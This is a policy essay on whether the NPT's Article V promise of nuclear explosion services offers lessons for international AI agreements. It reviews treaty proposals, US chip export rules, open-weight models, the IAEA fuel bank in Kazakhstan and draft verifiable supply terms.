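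The superintelligence draft takes a similar approach. Its preamble includes the phrase "seeking to preserve access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems". The operative rule, in Article VI, gives sales of AI chips between parties "a presumption of approval". Sales of the machines that make chips, which would give a country lasting independence, have no such presumption. They would need the consent of every member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China. The council could also limit the number of chips made worldwide each year. The limits are meant to leave room for replacing old chips and for modest growth, but a right to buy would be worth less in a shortage.

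*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of this draft for general readers on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does mention paying for benefits. States could make voluntary contributions for purposes including "beneficial uses of safe AI". The agency's regular budget, which would cover inspections, would come from compulsory contributions. Funding to help poorer members would therefore be less certain than funding for inspections.

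The most recent proposal, Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), examines when and how states should relax or end limits on AI development, but recommends no benefit clause. That is reasonable for a paper about exit, but its timetable would matter to a state that had come to rely on a supplied service. The agreement would end after five years unless the parties settled on conditions for relaxing it or extended it by two more. A party could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose this notice period partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre had taken about four months. Four months would give a rival state time to react, but a health service that had built its work around another country's model would have very little time to replace it.

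### What the recipient gives up, and what it pays

None of these plans exactly repeats the NPT's exchange, in which most states renounced a technology that a few kept. Under O'Keefe's plan, members would regulate their frontier developers but could continue development. Under Belfield's, compliant states would import chips partly to train their own frontier models. Under the superintelligence draft, everyone would stop, including the United States and China, and states would share existing models and safe, specialised applications.

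The closest match to Article V is a recommendation by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) that the US government support access to useful AI applications abroad "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". The hope is that a government with good applications will feel less need for large computing facilities of its own. The recipient would promise nothing in return and could decide to build such facilities at any time. It would also have no claim if access to the applications ended.

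The superintelligence draft denies chips to states that do not join, and Scher and colleagues count access to chips as a reason to join. But the ban on chip sales would not stop an outsider from renting monitored chips in a member's data centre over the internet. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could block such rentals, and could also stop outsiders from using AI models through the APIs that developers sell. Otherwise, a state that wanted only a hosted service could have it without joining. The 1969 dispute over whether the explosion service should be open to states outside the NPT raised a similar question.

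Critics have also objected that such agreements create two classes of states. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports the criticism that a "club" of advanced states could deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear regime has done. Belfield accepts that his agreement could face the same complaint and that large importers of chips, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent the limits. He replies that American export controls already restrict chips, and that under his agreement a state would at least know what it had to do to get them.

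Price receives even less attention. O'Keefe says that access could be "subsidized" but not by how much or who would check. He notes that arms-control bodies have often been short of money and cautions against assuming that states will be more generous in future. Belfield speaks of purchases, which suggests market prices. Article VI of the superintelligence draft requires approval and tracking of chip sales but sets no price. Leaving the price unsettled could be costly for recipients. A hosted model uses chips and electricity every time it answers a request, so a subsidy would have to continue for as long as people used the service.

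### If the supplier does not deliver

The proposals cover recipients that break the rules more fully than suppliers that fail to provide. Under O'Keefe's plan, states that did not comply would risk expulsion, which would cut them off from frontier hardware and software. That is a serious threat to a country that imports both. It might also work against a leading state, because the supply chain runs through several allies. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only producer of a machine needed to make them. The Netherlands and Taiwan would therefore have some leverage if they insisted that the United States keep its promises to poorer members, but the poorer members would have almost none of their own.

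The treaty draft on the book's website sets out a procedure for complaints. A party that suspects a breach notifies the other party, which must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not resolve the concern, a 15-member Executive Council can investigate. On finding a violation, the council can order extra monitoring, require the offender to surrender hardware or call for sanctions. But the article on chips does not oblige anyone to sell them, so a state that asked for chips and got none would have no violation to report.

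The website's version gives ten of the council's 15 seats to elected members from different regions, so recipients could hold a majority. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with only the United States and China and can act only when both agree. Either could therefore block a decision in favour of a recipient it had disappointed.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats these questions as unsolved. It lists about 400 questions for researchers, including what might help rival states that threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects reach a verified agreement instead. It suggests benefit-sharing as a possible mechanism but does not design a benefit-sharing scheme.

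### Article V's absence from the AI proposals

Although these authors borrow freely from nuclear history, none appears to have used Article V as a precedent. Scher and colleagues quote the bans on transferring nuclear weapons and materials in Articles I and III. Belfield models his export rule on Article III, and Finke discusses the right to withdraw under Article X. O'Keefe draws loosely on the treaty and the IAEA as a whole.

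The notes to the superintelligence draft come closest to discussing Article V's promise of peaceful nuclear explosions. In them, Scher and colleagues quote a passage from the NPT's preamble on peaceful nuclear technology, including by-products that nuclear-weapon states might derive "from the development of nuclear explosive devices". They cite the passage as a model for inviting the world to share in a technology's benefits, but do not discuss Article V itself.

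Others begin with President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which offered countries nuclear technology for civil use in return for international oversight. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author examined how well that exchange would work for AI and concluded that Atoms for Peace helped to create the IAEA but in some cases also sped up the spread of nuclear weapons. Because Atoms for Peace shared reactors, materials and training, which recipients could keep, it is a better guide to exporting chips or model weights than to offering a hosted service, in which the supplier keeps the model.

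### American supply in practice

The US government has shaped other countries' access to frontier AI mainly through export controls. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips, chiefly to keep China from buying or building them. Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which control important parts of the supply chain, have cooperated. Belfield judged in 2024 that smuggling was fairly small and that China was still years away from making comparable chips.

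In its last days, President Joe Biden's administration published a much broader rule, the AI diffusion rule. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it covered the sale of the most powerful chips and the storage of advanced model weights in every country. It sorted countries into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. A country's group would have helped determine whether it could run frontier AI on its own soil or had to rely on hosted services.

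The rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. A week earlier, President Donald Trump's administration signalled that it meant to replace the rule with a simpler one, though it had reportedly not made a final decision. Governments that had studied the rule to learn how many chips they could expect had to start again. Because the United States had set the terms by regulation, not treaty, a new administration could plan to replace them within months without negotiating with the countries affected.

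By July 2025 the United States government was also working with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres in the Gulf. CNAS advised it to continue, with safeguards to ensure that neither country overtook the United States in computing. It also recommended investment funds to promote American AI projects abroad. Under this advice, the Gulf states would have large computing facilities on their own territory and so be much less exposed than users of a hosted service, but the United States would aim to keep them permanently behind.

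Suppliers also have a security reason to hold back weights. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Companies below that level could not be expected to stop criminal syndicates or disloyal employees, let alone a capable foreign state, from stealing a model. Each additional site that stores the weights is another place they could be stolen from, whereas a hosted service can reach users in a hundred countries while the weights stay in a few well-guarded buildings.

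### Open-weight models as an alternative

A state that cannot get a frontier service, or does not trust the supplier, can use an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The state needs chips to run the model but does not need the developer's continuing permission, and the developer cannot take back a copy once the state has downloaded it.

The value of a supplied service therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The American lead over China roughly indicates this lag, because several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. Finke, citing a 2026 estimate, puts American models about seven months ahead. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Neither figure measures the open-weight lag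 directly, because some American models are open, some Chinese ones are closed, and a developer may publish a weaker model than its best. That lag could be longer than seven months.

A lag of this length is consistent with the trend in training methods. If the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold in a year, it almost halves in seven months. A developer with about half as many chips as the leader could then match the leader's model seven months later, if it knew of the improvements. Scher and colleagues' examples of near-frontier models in 2025 include two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B.

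A model that is seven months or even a year behind may be good enough for many civil purposes, such as translating documents or helping teachers. A supplier's offer would then be attractive mainly for its price and reliability, or for tasks that only the newest models can do. Defence against cyberattacks may be one such task, because an attacker with a newer model could have the advantage.

Open weights are a less dependable alternative for the future. No developer is obliged to publish its next model, and a company that publishes weights today can stop when it has more to gain by selling access. International agreements could also limit the supply of open weights. O'Keefe's plan would allow export controls on the weights of models known to be very dangerous. The superintelligence draft would prohibit new training above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B exceeded.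 People could keep the copies they had already downloaded, but the ban would apply whether a developer planned to publish a new model or offer it as a service.

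## What Article V implies for a promise of AI services

Article V is a useful guide for AI agreements only if nuclear explosions and AI are alike in the ways that matter to a promise of supply. Horowitz and Kahn, two American defence-policy researchers, argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that nuclear governance is a misleading model for AI. They say that AI is useful across the whole economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and the most important political use of fission is the bomb. AI also has no ingredient that suppliers can withhold as they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but they are reportedly smuggled into China on a large scale, better methods reduce the need for them, and trained models are easy to copy. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's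 position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, like that of engines or electricity.

Horowitz and Kahn call the non-proliferation system "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials", which works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. They prefer to model AI governance on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. They accept that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, which would make AI's value more like that of nuclear weapons.

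Hatz's review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, answers critics of this kind, though it does not name Horowitz and Kahn's article. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful without providing an institution to copy, because it can supply concepts, make ambitious options respectable, and warn against arrangements that failed. The technologies need not be closely alike for a warning to be useful, since learning why a nuclear arrangement would not work for AI is itself a lesson. But she also relays historians' cautions that these events happened only once and that nobody can rerun them with one cause removed.

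Horowitz and Kahn's objection is strong against plans to contain AI by controlling its ingredients, but weaker against lessons from Article V, which was a promise to supply something. Article V had no deadline, price formula or complaints procedure, and these omissions would weaken a promise to supply vaccines just as much. Still, the differences Horowitz and Kahn list change several of the lessons.

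### A benefit that already exists

The main doubt about Article V was whether nuclear explosions would ever do useful civil work at an acceptable price. AI services already have customers. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that ChatGPT gained a million users within days and 100 million within months. The warning that a promised benefit may never arrive therefore does not apply to services already on sale. A government can try such a service before it signs an agreement and later compare what it receives with what it tried.

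The warning does apply to promises about future AI. A treaty that offered its members a share in the medical discoveries of a later model would promise "potential benefits" in the same sense as Article V did in 1968.

The existing market for AI services also creates a problem that Article V did not have. In 1968 no state could buy a nuclear explosion elsewhere, so access was worth something in itself. Many governments can already buy AI services as ordinary customers, so a promise of continued access would not compensate them for their restraint. An offer has to include something the market does not, such as a lower price, a guaranteed quantity or protection against being cut off.

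### Who decides when a model is ready

Under Article V, the suppliers judged whether a use was feasible, and no deadline forced them to decide. AI developers have the same discretion. They decide when a model is safe to release, who may use it and which functions to switch off. They can also use their best model internally while selling an older one. If a treaty promised access to "available" frontier models, the supplier would determine which models were available.

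Outsiders would find it harder to challenge a decision to delay AI services on safety grounds than a decision about canals. Engineers could publish their estimates of how stable a crater would be, but the developer holds much of the evidence that a model is dangerous, and publishing it might help people misuse the model. The recipient might therefore be unable to tell whether a supplier was delaying for a good reason or a bad one.

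A timetable would help if it also bound the providers, unlike the NPT's, which bound only the recipients. An AI agreement could make a recipient's promise not to build frontier AI take effect only when an independent tester confirms that the service is running.

The agreement would also have to bind AI companies. The Atomic Energy Commission made and owned the American explosives, so the government that signed the NPT could have supplied them itself. Private firms own most advanced AI. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. A government that promised AI services would need contracts with its companies or a law compelling them to deliver. Klyman and Piliero point to the Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. A similar clause would stop a government from excusing a failed delivery as a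 private business decision.

### What a recipient learns from the outputs

Under Article V, the supplier would have kept control of the explosive, so a country could have received a harbour without learning anything about making a bomb. A hosted model also stays with its supplier, but the recipient can learn a good deal from its outputs. Developers can train a new model on an existing model's answers, a technique called distillation. The new model acquires some of the older one's abilities, even without access to the older model's weights. A recipient can also ask a hosted model to write training software, find errors in it or suggest experiments.

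The lesson about custody therefore applies only partly to AI services. Custody prevents the recipient from copying the model and lets the supplier end the service, but it does not prevent the recipient from using the service to become a competitor.

Suppliers could respond by limiting the number of requests, hiding the model's intermediate reasoning or forbidding customers to train on its answers. These measures would make the service less useful or be hard to enforce. An education ministry serving ten million pupils and a laboratory collecting training data would both send huge numbers of varied requests. To tell them apart, the supplier might have to read the requests, some of which would contain a government's confidential business. The IAEA's 1972 observation guidelines protected the supplier's secrets because the device contained them. An AI agreement would have to protect the recipient's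 secrets as well, perhaps by having a neutral auditor investigate suspicious use.

The leakage of knowledge also makes the offer more attractive. India's scientists would have gained no expertise from an explosion that foreigners carried out, but programmers and researchers can learn from working with a hosted model. The supplier may then be more reluctant to offer the service to the states most tempted by it.

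### Who pays for the research

Article V required the price of peaceful nuclear explosions to exclude research costs. This cost the United States little, because its weapons programme had already paid for most of the research. AI companies have to recover their research costs from customers, or investors will stop funding new models, so a promise of AI services could not adopt the same rule unchanged.

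The size of the sacrifice would depend on the recipient. If a poor country could not afford the normal price, a company would lose little by charging it only the running cost, as long as the country could not resell the service. Drug companies sometimes sell medicines cheaply in poor countries for the same reason. But a rich country that could build its own frontier model is a valuable customer at full price, and its restraint is worth more to the supplier's government. A large discount for such a country would reduce the company's revenue, and the supplier's government would probably have to make up the loss from taxes.

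A rule based on running costs would also be hard to check, because companies regard those costs as trade secrets. American officials made a simpler promise in the 1960s, that foreign customers would pay no more than domestic ones. An auditor could check whether a supplier kept such a promise by comparing contracts. The promise would stop the supplier from overcharging states that had given up the means to build their own, relative to its domestic customers, though the service could still be expensive.

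### "Civil" and "sovereign" models

The exemption Brazil wanted for civil nuclear explosives would have undone the NPT's ban. A state that joined an AI agreement might similarly ask to keep building frontier models for civil use, or a "sovereign" model under its own control.

Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has hard lines between civil and military use. A power reactor can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, they say, but no "mode" separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones. A model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The line was less firm than they suggest even for reactors, since India opened its plutonium plant as part of a civil programme. There was no such line for nuclear explosives, so in this respect Article V resembles the AI problem more closely than the rest of the nuclear system does.

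An exemption for civil frontier models would therefore undo a ban on building them. Klyman and Piliero note that safeguards are cheap to remove by further training, so a government that held the weights of a civil model could convert it at any time. A workable rule would have to depend on what a model can do or how much computing went into it, not on what its owner intends. Mexico read the Treaty of Tlatelolco the same way.

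The lesson applies less strongly to models below the frontier. Even the smallest nuclear charge was a weapon, so the NPT could not allow small ones. Horowitz and Kahn point out that the value of AI rises by degrees, so an agreement could allow models up to some limit. A state could then train a model in its own language or adapt an open-weight one without opening a loophole. Negotiators would have to revise the limit regularly, because better methods let developers do more with the same computing power. "Sovereign" AI may also mean only that a state runs someone else's model in its own data centre, which gives it control over daily use without requiring it to develop a frontier model.

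### When safety limits shrink the promise

The treaties of 1963 and 1976 restricted the promised explosion service long before governments banned it. Promised AI services could be restricted in the same way, and the risk may be greater because the agreement that promises them would probably exist to make AI safer.

The effect on recipients would depend on the kind of limit. A ban on training larger models would leave existing services running but stop them from improving. A restriction on use could take away something people already rely on. For example, if a supplier blocked a wide range of chemistry questions to stop people from making nerve agents, a country's drug researchers would immediately lose part of the service.

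Recipients accepted the loss of peaceful explosions in 1996 partly because the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty also bound the nuclear-weapon states. An AI agreement could likewise allow a safety restriction only if it also applied to the supplier's own companies and agencies. Some exceptions would be necessary, since a supplier might let a few of its own laboratories study a dangerous ability to defend against it. If a restriction removed a large part of the service, the recipient should be able to reopen the agreement, because it would have given up building its own models in return for that service.

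### Build or accept: an illustration with invented numbers

India's refusal to join the NPT showed that offering a service has little influence on a government that wants independence. A simple calculation shows when an offer could change a state's decision.

Suppose a state could build its own frontier model. Let V be the value of having it, C the cost of building it, and S the penalties that other states would impose, such as lost trade. Building is worth V − C − S. The state could instead promise not to build in exchange for a service worth B, which the supplier will deliver with probability p. If an undelivered service is worth nothing, the offer is worth p × B, and the state should accept it if p × B is more than V − C − S.

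Take V as $50 billion over ten years, C as $30 billion and S as $10 billion, so that building is worth $10 billion:

| Worth of the service if delivered (B) | Offer at p = 0.2 | Offer at p = 0.9 | Value of p at which the offer equals building |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.9 billion | None |
| $20 billion | $4 billion | $18 billion | 0.5 |
| $40 billion | $8 billion | $36 billion | 0.25 |

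Raising p from 0.2 to 0.9 adds 0.7 × B to the value of the offer. If B is $1 billion, that is only $0.7 billion, and the state builds even if delivery is certain. If B is $40 billion, it is $28 billion, and the state accepts the offer instead of building.

Article V belongs in the top row because a supplied explosion was worth almost nothing to most countries once craters had proved unreliable and the gas unsaleable. A deadline or a complaints procedure would have made delivery more likely but would have changed few governments' decisions. AI services may belong in the lower rows. If they do, the same drafting weaknesses could decide whether a state accepts the offer, because a state that values the service has good reason to ask how likely delivery is.

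A broken promise can also do harm. Suppose a state comes to rely on the service and would lose $20 billion if the supplier withdrew it. With B at $40 billion, the offer is worth 40p − 20(1 − p), which exceeds $10 billion only when p is above 0.5, twice the earlier figure. States would have to judge p from the supplier's conduct, such as the American delay of India's reactor fuel or the 2025 plan to replace the new rule on chip exports.

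Now suppose the state also wants military uses and freedom from foreign control, and these raise V to $100 billion. Building is then worth $60 billion, so the state would prefer it to a service worth $40 billion, even if delivery were certain. India was probably in this position with nuclear explosions. The supplier could offer security guarantees or shared control of the model, but improving the hosted service would leave the state just as dependent on a foreign supplier.

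At the other extreme, a state that would have to spend $200 billion to build a model would not build one anyway. Offering it a service might be fair, or might win its vote for a treaty, but would not prevent a rival model. Services could therefore change behaviour mainly in states that can build a model and would do so largely for economic reasons.

V and B should both measure what the state would gain beyond an open-weight model it could download. If free models are good enough for most business and government work, the economic gains from building and from a supplied service are both small. V still includes any value the state places on prestige or a military lead, so a service is even less likely to persuade the state not to build. The formula also leaves out the option of accepting the service and still training a smaller model.

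### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA has backed a promise of supply with physical stock. It owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the main ingredient of fuel for most power reactors, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan, for states whose normal supply fails. Rauf (2015), a former IAEA official, recounts that in 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called for assured fuel supplies so that fewer countries would build plants to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Such plants can also produce material for bombs. Like Article V, the reserve was meant to give states less reason to acquire a dangerous technology by offering them a reliable supply.

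Unlike Article V, the nuclear fuel bank did not require states to give anything up. According to a restricted IAEA document quoted in Fox News' *IAEA board approves nuclear fuel bank*, member states' right to expand their own fuel production "shall remain intact".

Warren Buffett offered $50 million for the fuel bank through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, on condition that IAEA member states provided another $100 million. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA approves NTI-supported fuel bank* (2010), the United States contributed $50 million, the European Union about $32 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Jawerth, in *Fully Stocked and Operational*, puts the initial pledges at $150 million, enough to set up the bank and cover its estimated running costs until 2036.

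The bank holds only 90 tonnes, in 60 steel cylinders, enough to fill the core of one 1,000-megawatt reactor or to refuel it three times. Rauf wrote in 2015 that the market supplied more than 380 reloads a year, so the bank holds less than one per cent of annual supply. It could rescue a country with one or two reactors but not replace the market. The IAEA also makes it a principle that the bank must not distort the market.

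A state can draw on the bank only if it meets these conditions, which an IAEA factsheet sets out:

- The supply of enriched uranium to one of its nuclear power plants has been disrupted.
- It cannot obtain the uranium on the market, from another government or by any other means.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which places all its nuclear material under IAEA inspection, and is complying with it.
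- It signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank.

The director general judges whether a request meets the conditions and keeps the IAEA's Board informed. Under the model supply agreement that Rauf describes, the state may use the uranium only at the affected plant and may not enrich it further or pass it on without the IAEA's consent. Rauf considers the conditions stricter than any national export controls.

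The IAEA also had to decide whether to let the countries that produced the uranium veto its release, as some of them wanted. IAEA officials objected that this would defeat the purpose of the bank, because a state that had lost its fuel in a political dispute might need the approval of the supplier that had cut it off. Rauf urged supplier states to accept the IAEA's own criteria instead.

Many developing countries were suspicious of the plan. The Group of 77, a large bloc of these countries, argued in its *Statement of the G-77 and China during the IAEA Board of Governors* (2009) that assurances of supply must not discourage states from developing their own fuel production. It also warned that a country with enriched uranium but no fabrication plant could still run out of fuel, because a reactor needs finished fuel assemblies, whose design usually belongs to the reactor's manufacturer. A state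 that stopped supplies for political reasons, it added, could claim that the cause was technical or commercial, and might then try to block the bank from supplying fuel. The group also objected to excluding states that were the subject of an open safeguards report, since such a report might rest on mere allegations.

In November 2009 eight states voted against a similar reserve that Russia proposed to hold at Angarsk, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*. In December 2010 the G77 (2010) was still warning against a "donor-driven decision" on the IAEA's bank, and it wanted to discuss who would pay compensation if fuel arrived late or not at all. The Board approved the bank the same day by 28 votes to none, with Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstaining and Pakistan absent, as AFP's *UN watchdog approves nuclear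 fuel bank* (2010) reported. Opposition was milder partly because the Board's membership had changed. A European diplomat quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* said that some strong opponents had left since the earlier vote.

Some of the sceptics, including Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan, had an interest in the matter because an international norm of relying on suppliers might have called their own small enrichment plants into question. That interest does not refute the practical objections. The bank's rules only partly answered the fear of obstruction. The director general decides on requests, but a state is ineligible while the Board is considering a safeguards issue about it.

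The bank's planners had hoped to have it working by the end of 2014, but the agreement with Kazakhstan alone took almost three and a half years to negotiate. The bank became operational on 17 October 2019, almost nine years after the Board approved it, and received the last of its uranium that December. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* later reported, citing the plant, that nobody had asked for any of the uranium. A Kazakh newspaper article, *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений* ("Safety beyond doubt") (Vologodskaya, 2026), reported that the stock still stood at 90 tonnes in January 2026. Inspectors had tested 24 of the 60 cylinders for leaks in 2023 and the rest in 2024.

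The bank is a form of insurance, so it can be worth having even though no country has requested its uranium. Countries have not needed that uranium because the market has kept supplying them, whereas they ordered no peaceful explosions because suppliers had nothing useful to sell. It is harder to say whether any country has decided against building an enrichment plant because of the bank. A government that trusted the market had little need of the bank, and one that feared isolation might not expect to meet the bank's conditions.

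An AI reserve could copy the bank's independence from suppliers, but its contents would lose value sooner. Rauf notes that enriched uranium does not deteriorate and is safe to store for many years. Stored model weights do not decay either, but newer models surpass them. The Group of 77's point about fuel assemblies also applies, because weights are useless to a country without the chips, software and engineers to run them. A nine-year delay would also be far more damaging, because the model chosen at the start would be obsolete before the reserve opened.

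### Terms that outsiders could check

A promise of AI services could avoid many of Article V's weaknesses if outsiders could determine whether the supplier had kept it. The following draft uses figures that negotiators would have to settle for themselves:

| Term | Draft wording | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The supplier answers up to an agreed volume of requests each month, 99 per cent of them within an agreed time. | An auditor compares the two sides' records. |
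| Quality | The recipient gets the supplier's best commercial model on the day domestic customers do. It is never more than six months behind the best model the supplier uses for its own work. | Independent testers send secret test questions through the recipient's accounts and examine the supplier's internal models. |
| Price | The recipient pays no more than the lowest domestic price for a similar volume. Poor countries pay only running costs. | An auditor inspects contracts and costs. |
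| Suspension | The supplier may suspend service only for proven serious misuse, a breach of the promise not to build, or a danger that leads it to suspend the same function at home. | An independent panel rules within 30 days. |
| Reserve | A third party holds a recent model and the computers to run it. It takes over if service stops for seven days for any reason. | The third party runs a full trial every year. |
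| Remedy | The recipient receives automatic payments from a deposit for missed service. After twelve months without service, its promise not to build lapses. | The auditor records every interruption. |

The quantity term would require the supplier to keep chips available for the recipient even when other customers would pay more for them. It has to specify a volume of requests served by a model that meets the quality term, because otherwise the supplier could meet it with a small, weak model. That volume has to grow if the recipient's hospitals and schools are to keep using the service as demand rises.

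The quality term would shorten the supplier's lead. Its companies could use a new model privately for at most six months before foreign customers caught up, and outside testers would learn what its unreleased models can do. The term could also conflict with safety, because the six-month rule would put pressure on the supplier to release a model it had kept back as dangerous. Negotiators could exempt models used only for safety research, but the supplier might then stretch that definition, so testers would need to see records of how it used the exempted models.

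Most of the revenue lost under the price term would be from sales to countries that could afford to pay more. The supplier's government would have to compensate its companies for selling at running cost, or accept that they would have less money for research. Even the rule on equal prices has a cost, because a company could not give a large domestic customer a special discount without also offering it to recipients that buy as much.

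Under the suspension term, the supplier would lose diplomatic leverage, because it would have to keep serving a government even during a serious dispute over trade or territory. Mexico sought a similar limit on suppliers in 1967, but the superpowers left it out of Article V. The leverage may be worth less than it seems, since Horowitz and Kahn point out that export controls encourage customers to find substitutes. The supplier could more legitimately worry that an attack would continue while it waited for a panel. It should therefore be able to block a suspected user or function at once and justify the decision afterwards, while the rest of the country's service continues.

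The reserve would need its own data centre, staff and security, and would add to the risk of theft. Using a model about a year old would reduce the damage if it were stolen and still keep most public services running. The phrase "for any reason" addresses the Group of 77's fear that a supplier would disguise a political cut-off as a technical fault. The third party must also be able to start the service without the supplier's consent, so the supplier would lose control over that copy of its model.

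The remedy would tie up the supplier's money in a deposit. More seriously, it could undermine the agreement's safety aims, because a recipient released from its promise not to build could become another frontier developer. A state that wanted to build might provoke a suspension to gain its release, so the release clause should not apply when the panel finds that the recipient caused the interruption. A supplier that rejected the clause would need to offer a larger deposit or a better reserve. Otherwise the recipient would remain bound after the service had ended, as the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states did when the United States closed Plowshare.
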